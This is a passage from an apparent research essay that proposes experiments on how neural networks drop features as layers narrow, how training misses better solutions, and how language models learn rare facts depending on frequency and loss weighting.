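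To know what the best network would do, researchers would have to estimate the lowest achievable loss at each width. They could train networks from many random starting points and from weights that already represent a chosen set of features. They could then compare the length and capacity of every feature's direction in the ordinary networks with those in the best one. Under rational neglect, the features that disappear as the layer narrows should be those whose capacity lowers the loss least, and changing only a feature's importance should change the width at which it disappears.

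The X-ray test could be part of the same experiment. Researchers would train networks on several sets of importances, then evaluate each network under every set, refitting only the output layer and using both the training data and new data. If a network does worse than another on the loss it was trained to minimize, even on the training data, then training missed a better solution. If it does worse only on new data, it probably had too few training examples.

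*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests whether models' choices satisfy six conditions for a stable preference and, in open-weight models, also directly reads the internal signal that represents utility. Combining choice tests with internal measurements in this way could also show whether a change in the loss alters what a network represents or only how the network uses it.

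The biographies of Gu and colleagues would allow a sharper test for stored facts. The number of copies sets a fact's frequency, and a weight on the loss for its tokens would set its importance. In the storage theory, the value of a bit is proportional to frequency times weight, so a fact at half the threshold frequency should be learnable once its weight is more than two. If the network instead fails to learn rare facts because it forgets them between appearances, raising the weight should help less than adding copies, because a higher weight makes each appearance count for more but doesn't shorten the gaps between them.
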